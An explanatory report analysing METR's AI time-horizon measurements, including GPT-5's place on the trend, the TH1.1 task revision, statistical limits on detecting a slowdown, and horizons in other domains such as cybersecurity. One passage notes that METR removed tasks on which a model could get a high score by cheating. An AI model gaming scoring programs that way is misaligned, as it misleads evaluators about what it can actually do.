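GPT-5's 50% horizon is longer than that of the professionals METR tested, but this is poor evidence that it had overtaken them. When Kwa and colleagues applied their formula to the human attempts, the professionals' 50% horizon was only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them to work on a task for up to eight. The researchers consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up on difficult tasks.

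METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work: the instructions are clear, a program can score the result, and a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt. Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 complications of real work, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would involve between 9 and 15. On HCAST, each additional complication lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict.

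However, the models improved at a similar rate on tidy and messy tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. The horizon may therefore overstate what a model can do in an ordinary job without overstating how quickly models are improving, at least for the moderately messy tasks that METR could test.

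## Was GPT-5 on METR's trend?

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the longest of any model it had tested. The previous record was 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, and the estimates were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4, according to figures tdko collected. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours, which included all three of those estimates.

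In January 2026, METR listed these results again with changes of a few minutes: 138 minutes for GPT-5, 109 for Grok 4, 94 for o3 and 86 for Opus 4. The calculations below use this list because it also gives new estimates for several of the models on the larger suite, TH1.1.

### Seven months or four?

METR had two trends to compare GPT-5 with. Over the long run, the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. Since 2024 it had doubled about every four months, though this faster trend was less certain. The two trends are hard to tell apart over a few months, but over a year a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and a four-month one multiplies it by 8.

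OpenAI released GPT-5 113 days after o3. The doubling time that this step implies is

doubling time = days × ln 2 / ln(later horizon / earlier horizon)

On TH1, the horizon grew from 94 to 138 minutes, a factor of 1.47, which gives a doubling time of about 204 days. On TH1.1, it grew from 121 to 214 minutes, a factor of 1.77, which gives a doubling time of about 137 days. The table compares GPT-5's horizon with extrapolations of each trend from o3.

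| Suite | o3 | GPT-5 if doubling every 7 months | GPT-5 if doubling every 4 months | GPT-5, METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 94 min | 136 min | 179 min | 138 min |
| TH1.1 | 121 min | 175 min | 230 min | 214 min |

On the tasks METR was using in August 2025, GPT-5 scored almost exactly what the seven-month trend predicted, and well below what the four-month trend predicted. At the time, this result supported the argument that the fast growth of 2024 had ended. The January revision removed most of that support, because GPT-5's new estimate is closer to the four-month prediction.

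Neither estimate rules out either trend. The confidence interval for GPT-5 is 68 to 281 minutes on TH1 and 117 to 480 minutes on TH1.1, and each interval contains both predictions. These intervals overstate the uncertainty in comparing two models, because both models attempted the same tasks. For example, when METR left out seven problematic tasks, the horizons of GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28 percent, so the ratio between them hardly changed. But the move to TH1.1 raised o3's horizon by 29 percent and GPT-5's by 55 percent, so changing the tasks can also change the ratio.

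The result also depends on the starting model. Grok 4 came out in July, 84 days after o3 and 29 days before GPT-5. On TH1, the step from o3 to Grok 4 implies a doubling time of 393 days, and the step from Grok 4 to GPT-5 implies one of 85 days. Both intervals are much too short to show that progress slowed sharply before Grok 4 or sped up sharply after it.

"On trend" can also refer to a model's distance from the fitted line instead of its gain over an earlier model. By that standard GPT-5 was ahead of the seven-month trend, because o3 was already above the line and GPT-5 kept up the pace. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max each reached their horizons one to three months earlier than the trend predicted, which means their horizons were 10 to 35 percent longer than predicted. This agrees with Beth Barnes's verdict at the launch,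 and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also suggested that capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend.

The 80% horizon gives more support for a slowdown. By tdko's figures, it was 20 minutes on TH1 for both o3 and Opus 4, and 25 minutes for GPT-5. That rise took 113 days, which implies a doubling time of almost a year, compared with 204 days over the long run. According to METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached only about 30 minutes in November, with a confidence interval of 9 to 80 minutes. On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

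The evidence is weak, though, because the 80% horizon is particularly sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. The horizon also didn't stay near 30 minutes for long. Calculations that METR (2026) published in March imply about 70 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, although this figure comes from the larger suite and a corrected fitting procedure.

### GPT-5's gain over GPT-4

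A comparison with GPT-4 covers a much longer period, so errors in the horizons matter less. Obsolete gives horizons of nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-4's horizon was 3,230 percent longer than GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 2,640 percent longer than GPT-4's. Obsolete took the smaller percentage increase as a sign of a relative slowdown, but added that less time had passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

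As in Epoch AI's comparison of the same models, the shorter interval more than offsets the smaller gain. A 3,230 percent increase in the horizon is growth by a factor of 33.3, and a 2,640 percent increase is growth by a factor of 27.4. The doubling time is the number of months divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor.

| Step | Months between releases | Growth factor | Doublings | Doubling time |
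|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 33.3 | 5.06 | 6.7 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 27.4 | 4.78 | 6.1 months |

If the horizon had only kept up the pace of the first step, GPT-5 would have reached about 1 hour 40 minutes.

The difference between 6.1 and 6.7 months is too small to show an acceleration, partly because METR never tested the original GPT-3. OpenAI no longer offered that model, so Kwa and colleagues tested its replacement, davinci-002, which OpenAI advertised as equally capable, and plotted the result at GPT-3's release date. If the original model's horizon was about six seconds instead of nine, the two doubling times would be equal. METR's August figures do show, however, no sign of slower growth after GPT-4.

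### How TH1.1 revised the record

METR released TH1.1 on 29 January 2026. It added 73 tasks from the HCAST collection that had passed quality checks since the original study. It also removed 15 tasks and updated 53 others, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new human completion time, and 13 both. METR made most of the removals and corrections because a task's description was confusing, its scoring program had errors, or a model could easily get a high score by cheating. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

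METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 35 percent, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and that of the November 2023 version fell 57 percent, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. As a result, GPT-5's horizon went from about 26 times that of the March 2023 version to about 61 times, and the doubling time between the two models fell from 6.2 months to 4.9.

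METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own platform, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old tasks with both. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score from 289 minutes to 270 and o3's from 94 to 78, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the revisions, and that most of the change came from the new tasks and from chance differences between runs. o3's horizon fell when METR changed only the software, so its overall increase must have come from the new tasks. GPT-5 was not one of the five models, so the comparison can't show how much of its 55 percent increase came from each source.

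Changing the tasks can raise one model's horizon and lower another's. GPT-4's horizon depends largely on tasks of a few minutes, and GPT-5's on tasks of a few hours. If the new short tasks were harder for AI than their human times suggest, and the new long ones were easier, GPT-4's measured horizon would fall and GPT-5's would rise. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them, but it considers the new suite better overall.

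The revision had very different effects on METR's three doubling times.

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1 (95% interval) | Doubling time on TH1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1 results for the models before GPT-4 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR still describes the long-run doubling time as seven months, although 196 days is closer to six and a half. The figure stayed the same because METR kept the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and because a straight line fitted to the whole period can keep its slope when individual points move. The points now fit the line slightly less well. With GPT-4 lower and GPT-5 higher, growth looks slower before GPT-4 and faster after it. The horizon doubled every 7.5 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and every 4.9 months between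 GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 7.5-month figure combines results from two suites, since it uses GPT-3's old horizon of nine seconds and GPT-4's new one of 3.5 minutes.

METR describes progress for models since 2023 as 20 percent faster on TH1.1 than on TH1. The doubling time is actually about 21 percent shorter, which means the horizon doubles about 26 percent more often. The new doubling time of 131 days is only just inside the old confidence interval. METR notes that this interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1 and TH1.1 share many tasks. The result shifted this much when only some of the tasks were replaced, which is a good reason not to treat any of these doubling times as exact.

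*METR Time Horizons*, a post that appeared after the revision, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth is a doubling time of 110 days, slower than METR's 89 days, which would mean about 17-fold growth a year. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast growth to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly only while it used a small part of their compute budgets.

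METR revised the January values again in March 2026, when a correction to its fitting procedure lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons from METR's corrected chart of about three hours for GPT-5 and four minutes for GPT-4. These rounded values imply a doubling time of a little over five months between the two models, still shorter than METR's August 2025 figures suggested.

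### The rest of 2025

The table lists METR's results for models released in 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The values are from January 2026, before the correction, except Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which tdko reported. A dash means METR's January list has no TH1.1 estimate for the model.

| Model | Release in 2025 | 50% horizon on TH1, minutes (95% interval) | 50% horizon on TH1.1, minutes (95% interval) |
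|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 16 April | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May | 75 (38–132) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 5 June | 39 | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 109 (48–235) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 114 (56–215) | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
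| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 122 (59–252) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 173 (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

For more than three months after GPT-5's release, no model in this table beat it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below it, Cole Wyeth, a commenter in tdko's thread, argued that the faster growth some people had expected had not held up. He had predicted that the exponential curve would soon flatten, but acknowledged that this was a single data point and that he might be proven wrong very soon. Another commenter replied that it was fairer to compare Sonnet 4.5 with Anthropic's previous Sonnet. On the January list, that comparison gives an increase from 75 to 122 minutes in about four months, a doubling time of roughly six months.

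GPT-5.1-Codex-Max narrowly broke GPT-5's record in November. METR first estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and called it an on-trend improvement. The estimate fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends, and was statistically compatible with both. But the gain over GPT-5, which was 104 days older, implies a doubling time of 319 days, even using the higher January estimate of 173 minutes. A model can be on the trend line despite improving slowly on its predecessor if the predecessor was above the line.

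Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon on TH1 was more than twice GPT-5's. The doubling times between four of the year's leading models show how much the pace seemed to change from one interval to the next.

| Step | Days | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 68 days | 50 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 204 days | 137 days |
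| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 102 days | 188 days |
| Whole period | 273 | 115 days | 113 days |

On both suites, growth was slower from o3 to GPT-5 than it had been in the spring, so people who compared GPT-5 with the months just before it had some reason to think that progress had slowed. But after GPT-5, growth picked up again on TH1 and slowed further on TH1.1. Because the pattern reverses when some of the tasks change, it is poor evidence of a real change in pace.

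Over the whole nine months, the suites give similar results. The horizon grew about fivefold and doubled in a little under four months, much faster than the long-run trend. This result still depends heavily on Opus 4.5, whose confidence interval on TH1.1 runs from under 3 hours to more than 12. The March correction matters less. If it lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20 percent and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the doubling time on TH1.1 would rise from 113 days to about 130.

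METR (2026), written in January by one of the original study's main authors, estimates that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the study was published, but says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was twice as long as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December, so GPT-5.2's horizon was about six hours. By METR's corrected figures, OpenAI's best horizon had therefore roughly doubled in the four months after GPT-5.

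In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

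## Could METR's data have revealed a slowdown if there had been one?

METR's figures for the summer of 2025 fit both a seven-month and a four-month doubling time. They are evidence against a slowdown only if one would probably have shown up in them.

Suppose the horizon had been doubling every four months, then slowed to doubling every eight. Over the next four months, it would grow by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2. Those two predictions differ by a factor of 1.41, which is smaller than the error on a single model's horizon. METR puts that error at about a factor of 2 in each direction, so a model with a measured horizon of two hours could have a true horizon anywhere from one to four hours.

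Measuring growth requires comparing estimates for two models, and both estimates have errors. These errors partly cancel because both models attempt the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe the errors as highly correlated between models, but METR later claimed only that the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller".

The table below shows how much the correlation matters. It assumes that the 95% interval for each model's horizon runs from half the estimate to double it, and that the errors are normally distributed on a log scale. A test detects the slowdown if the measured growth differs significantly, at the 5% level, from what the old pace predicts.

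| Correlation between the two errors | Measured growth over four months if the true factor is 1.41 (95% range) | Chance of detecting the slowdown after four months | Months until that chance reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 to 3.8 | 11% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 to 2.8 | 17% | 11 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 to 2.3 | 28% | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 to 1.9 | 59% | 5 |

Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models complete. Part of this correlation arises because all models find long tasks hard, so the errors in their horizons may be less correlated than that. If they are, METR's data would probably not have revealed a halving of the pace between o3 and GPT-5. The true odds of detection are worse than the table suggests, because a company can release a model a little ahead of or behind the trend.

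A complete stop would have been easier to detect. A comparison of two models four months apart would have about an even chance of detecting it if the correlation were 0.5, and a 79 percent chance if the correlation were 0.75.

Errors did not cancel when METR changed its task suite in January 2026. By METR's figures, the change multiplied the measured growth between o3 and GPT-5 by 1.2, which on a logarithmic scale is half the difference between the two paces in the example.

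### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

A task provides little information about a model that almost always passes or almost always fails it, so the most informative tasks are those close to the model's horizon. During 2025 the longest horizon rose from about one hour to about five, but the original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours.

Running each task several times adds little information. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, models either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. Eight attempts at each of 14 tasks therefore provide far less information than 112 independent results.

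A rough calculation shows how sensitive the horizon is to a single task. Suppose a model passes 7 of the 14 tasks, and a slightly better one passes 8. The odds of success rise from 1 to 1.33. If these tasks alone determined the horizon, and the curve had the slope of about 0.815 calculated earlier for GPT-5, the horizon would grow by a factor of

(8/6)^(1/0.815) = 1.42

One extra task would make as much difference as whether the doubling time was four months or eight. The effect is smaller in METR's actual calculation because the curve is also fitted to the other 156 tasks.

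In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of METR's researchers wrote that they had chosen to make roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive. METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people. By January 2026, METR acknowledged that the suite's size, originally adequate, was becoming a problem because too few of its tasks were longer than two hours.

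### Tasks that developers can prepare for

According to METR's published descriptions, many of the HCAST tasks in the critical range are cybersecurity contests or machine learning jobs. AI companies have their own reasons to train models for these, so models could improve faster on METR's tasks than on other work even if no company tried to raise its score. This could hide a slowdown in other kinds of work.

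The HCAST contributor had a related concern that some tasks, and in some cases their solutions, are available online. A later model's training data can only contain more of them than an earlier model's, which would make progress look faster than it was.

In a March 2026 audit of its own method, METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks, which make up 15 percent of the new suite. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10 percent. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

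Almost all of that drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation problems. The audit gives no reason to think leaked tasks inflated the mid-2025 results. But it can't rule out gains from training on similar tasks, because such training would raise scores on the private tasks too.

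### Long tasks that nobody has timed

METR estimated how long some tasks take humans instead of measuring it, including for 29 percent of the tasks in the new suite. The HCAST contributor distrusted these estimates. For one task, METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and both were paid more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data also gave 18 hours for the easy version of this task and 10 for the hard version.

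However, when the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the tasks whose lengths were estimated, the trend hardly changed, possibly because models failed most of these tasks anyway, so errors in the estimates had little effect on the curves. The contributor warned that this might not hold for the next year's models.

METR later found that 80 percent of individual timed attempts by humans were within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of 4. Averaging several attempts reduces the error, but many tasks have only a few.

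Random errors like these probably make the strongest models' horizons too long, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated. METR tried to estimate the size of this bias by adding more noise to the task lengths, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers these figures very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, this kind of noise didn't distort the comparison between o3 and GPT-5 much.

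A systematic error in the times for long tasks would be more serious. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. For example, suppose METR's times were correct for tasks of an hour and a half but 1.41 times too long for tasks of around three hours. If the true horizon grew by a factor of 1.41 in four months, it would appear to have doubled, so a slowdown to doubling every eight months would look like continued doubling every four months. If the recorded times were too short instead, steady progress would look like a slowdown.

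### The choice of curve

The fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026 came from regularization, in this case a penalty on steep curves. Regularization can keep a statistical model from fitting the noise in a small sample, but here it made every curve slightly too flat. This tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, so growth looked faster than it was.

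o3 and GPT-5 are close enough in capability that most of this error, which reached 20 percent for some recent models, probably cancels. For a comparison between GPT-4 and the models of late 2025, the correction matters more, though it is small compared with the total growth.

Even without the penalty, the standard curve can give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. The curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task, but models occasionally do, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

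METR tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100 percent. A version that gives every model the same slope most accurately predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Because 80% horizons depend heavily on each model's individual slope, this is another reason to be cautious about their apparent stagnation in 2025.

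Equal ratios of human time may also not represent equal improvements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates how hard each task is for AI, and finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard. By these estimates, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of models from GPT-4 through 2024 were mostly in the 2-to-30-minute range, and those of the leading 2025 models were above it. So if the horizon had kept doubling at the same rate, the underlying ability would have been improving faster in 2025 than before.

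METR's published horizons avoid most of this distortion, largely by accident, because the flat region has less effect on a curve that assumes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The same analysis calculated an ability score for each model without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. For the strongest models, the different fitting methods also gave nearly the same curves.

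### A curve that levels off

Some critics questioned whether the data show exponential growth. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's results: steady exponential growth, two kinds of faster growth, and one that eventually levels off. All four fitted the existing data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The exponential curve had a doubling time of about 4.3 months (95% interval: 3.7 to 5.1). Moss considers this interval too narrow because the calculation treats the human task times as exact.

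*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the data from METR's original study and concluded that a plateau was plausible. Kwa and colleagues had already accepted part of this argument. They noted that the beginning of any S-shaped curve looks very much like an exponential, so nobody can predict from the early part whether or when growth will level off.

These analyses are a good reason to distrust long-range forecasts, but they are not evidence that progress had slowed by August 2025, because a curve that may later plateau can still be rising at full speed. Later results have also ruled out a plateau at the summer 2025 level. METR's lowest noise-adjusted estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon, using only private tasks, is 5 hours 9 minutes, well above the roughly three hours that METR's corrected chart shows for GPT-5.

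### Six years of data and four months of data

METR's main defence is that its study was about the long-run trend, not the exact horizon of any one model. METR says the slope would be much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the data cover such a wide range. Its researchers told the HCAST contributor that they were most confident that the trend was exponential, less confident in the doubling time, even less in individual horizons, and least confident in how well any of these results apply to real software work.

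This defence works for the long-run trend. If o3's horizon were wrong by a factor of 2, the number of doublings since GPT-2, 11 or 12, would change by one, or about 9 percent. But over four months at the faster pace, the horizon should double only once, and the same error could erase that doubling or turn it into two.

METR's researchers made a similar calculation when the contributor tried to measure the trend using only private HCAST tasks. Using only 32 of the 170 tasks widens the error bars by a factor of about 2.3. It also limits the data to models from the two years since GPT-4, because earlier ones failed all of these tasks. That is a third of the original period, which triples the error in the slope, so the total error is about 6.9 times as large. The researchers said that this threw away all the study's statistical power. Four months is an eighteenth of the original six years, so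 by the same rule a slope measured over one summer would have an error about 18 times as large, even with the full set of tasks and just as many models.

For example, METR's researchers fitted the trend in an early version of their graph using only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of one another. When they extended the trend by 12 months, the 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 30 minutes to two years. Adding the SWAA tasks, and with them the oldest models, narrowed the interval a lot.

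The nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 provide a stronger test than the summer alone. On TH1.1, the confidence intervals for the two models don't overlap, so a complete stop lasting from February to November 2025 is very unlikely.

A halving of the pace is harder to exclude, even over this longer period. The measured growth was a factor of 5.3, with a 95% range of about 2.1 to 14 if the two models' errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. Doubling every four months would give a factor of 4.7, every seven months 2.4, and every eight months 2.2. The two slower paces are only just inside the range. If the errors are correlated, the range is probably narrow enough to exclude them, but the March correction lowers the measured growth, which could put them back inside it.

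## Was the growth confined to software and mathematics?

METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its trend could have continued even if AI had stopped improving at everything else. Measuring a single domain can be misleading. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025), a similar analysis of chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days, although those programs could only play chess.

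In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether other domains followed the same trend. It estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, mostly from scores others had already published.

### Estimating a horizon from a published score

METR chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some data on how long the tasks take people. It fitted nearly the same curve as in its original study, but allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

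Some benchmarks have published results for each task, or separate scores for easy, medium and hard tasks, so METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope of the curve. Others have only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, at which doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. It then searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

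Much depends on that assumption. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and the other half take 40.

| Overall score | Horizon with METR's assumed slope | Horizon if the true slope is twice as steep |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 80% | 112 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 90% | 298 minutes | 96 minutes |

A model that scores 90 percent gets a horizon of about five hours, even though no task takes longer than 40 minutes. A wrong slope can also distort the rate of growth. Going from 80 to 90 percent multiplies the horizon by 2.7 with the assumed slope but only by 1.7 with the steeper one. METR found this problem on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, where the true slope is much steeper than the assumed one, so the shortcut made progress look too fast. The shortcut did better on METR's own suite, where its horizons were within a factor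 of two of the original ones, and usually within 25 percent.

The human times were often rough too. For the MATH benchmark, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and solved 24. For LiveCodeBench, he assumed 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long similar ones had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

### Similar growth at very different levels

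The table summarises METR's results. For self-driving, it gives only the doubling time because METR's figure comes from road data instead of test tasks.

| Domain | Source of the data | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research tasks | METR's own suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months since 2024 |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
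| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH and a mock AIME | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months (about 3 on the mock AIME) |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld and WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to the domains above |
| Self-driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | – | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME and CG-Bench | Not meaningful | – |

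METR's own suite is in the middle of the range for software, science and mathematics, so the fast growth it recorded was not limited to its tasks. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, though some of the data are too noisy to rule out a moderate slowdown. The study came out before GPT-5's release in August 2025, so it can't show whether growth in these domains slowed then.

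Computer use had by far the shortest horizons. OSWorld tests models on simple desktop tasks, such as changing a setting or editing a file. Ho reported that people complete about 73 percent of its tasks, taking a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI system in May 2025 completed 42.5 percent. METR suggested that poor tools might partly explain the short horizons, since OSWorld's creators had traced more than 75 percent of a sample of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But that might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying structure instead of looking at the screen.

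Making up a 50-fold difference in horizon takes between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at one doubling every four months. This agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind the other domains. The gap may be larger still for physical tasks. In January 2026, one of METR's researchers estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

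Self-driving improved much more slowly than anything else METR measured. Its horizon doubled every 20 months, which multiplies it by 1.5 a year, whereas doubling every four months would multiply it by 8. METR counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task, and used takeover records from a website that combines surveys with data from tracking apps. Drivers may use the Tesla system only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Tesla's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead. The slow growth shows that AI systems do not all improve at the same pace, but it is weak evidence about chatbots such as GPT-5.

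### Where the method fails

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28.

Video length was a poor measure of task length when METR used it for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes, and 67.4 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is not a credible measure of ability. A person can often skip to the relevant part of a long video, so answering a question about an hour-long video may take much less than an hour.

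METR also tried measuring only the parts of each video needed to answer the question. When it ran the small model GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, doubling the length of those parts lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the confidence interval included zero.

The failure on freelance programming jobs is more surprising, because they resemble METR's own tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance jobs, the price of a job did not significantly predict whether o1 could do it. Price should be a reasonable proxy for hours of work, and one of METR's researchers wrote in 2026 that he still didn't know why the relationship was missing. For domains like these, a plain percentage score is a better measure of progress than a horizon.

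### Faster growth in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured time horizons on its own cybersecurity tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of task models could complete half the time rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated a doubling time of about eight months, which it described as an upper bound.

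In February 2026, AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons from eight months to 4.7. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls the change an acceleration, but the starting date may explain part of it. The new estimate covers only the period since reasoning models emerged in late 2024, while the chart behind the eight-month figure goes back to early 2023. The new estimate also uses the 80% horizon, but this probably matters less, because AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months at both the 50% and 80% levels.

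AISI's suite tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, for example by attacking a website or working out how a compiled program operates. This is only part of what a real attack requires. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what models can do but makes results easier to compare over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

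Only six tasks take eight hours or more, so the horizons of the strongest 2026 models are very uncertain. This matters less for the 2025 models, whose horizons were much shorter. The 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

Two independent projects also found fast growth in cybersecurity. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) used five cybersecurity benchmarks to estimate a doubling time of about five months. He had first shared the work that June. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research later found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

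The projects disagree much more about how long the horizons are than about how fast they grew. Peters estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, less than a tenth of AISI's figure for the same period. Peters gave models only one attempt at each task, and the choice of tasks probably also matters. All of these estimates point to rapid improvement since 2024. But cybersecurity is closely related to software, and METR's suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, so the estimates are better evidence that METR measured its domain correctly than that progress was broad.

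### The argument about checkable answers

Computers can check answers in software, mathematics and cybersecurity contests, which could explain the fast growth in these areas. Reinforcement learning requires a grade for every attempt a model makes. Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that a program can check a calculation or a formal proof and run tests on code. Automatic grading makes computing power the main limit on training, rather than the time and cost of hiring people to grade every attempt.

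A question can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Toner's example is whether a series of reactions will produce a certain chemical, since checking may require a laboratory experiment. A poem has no single correct version, but a program can easily check whether it has the required number of lines.

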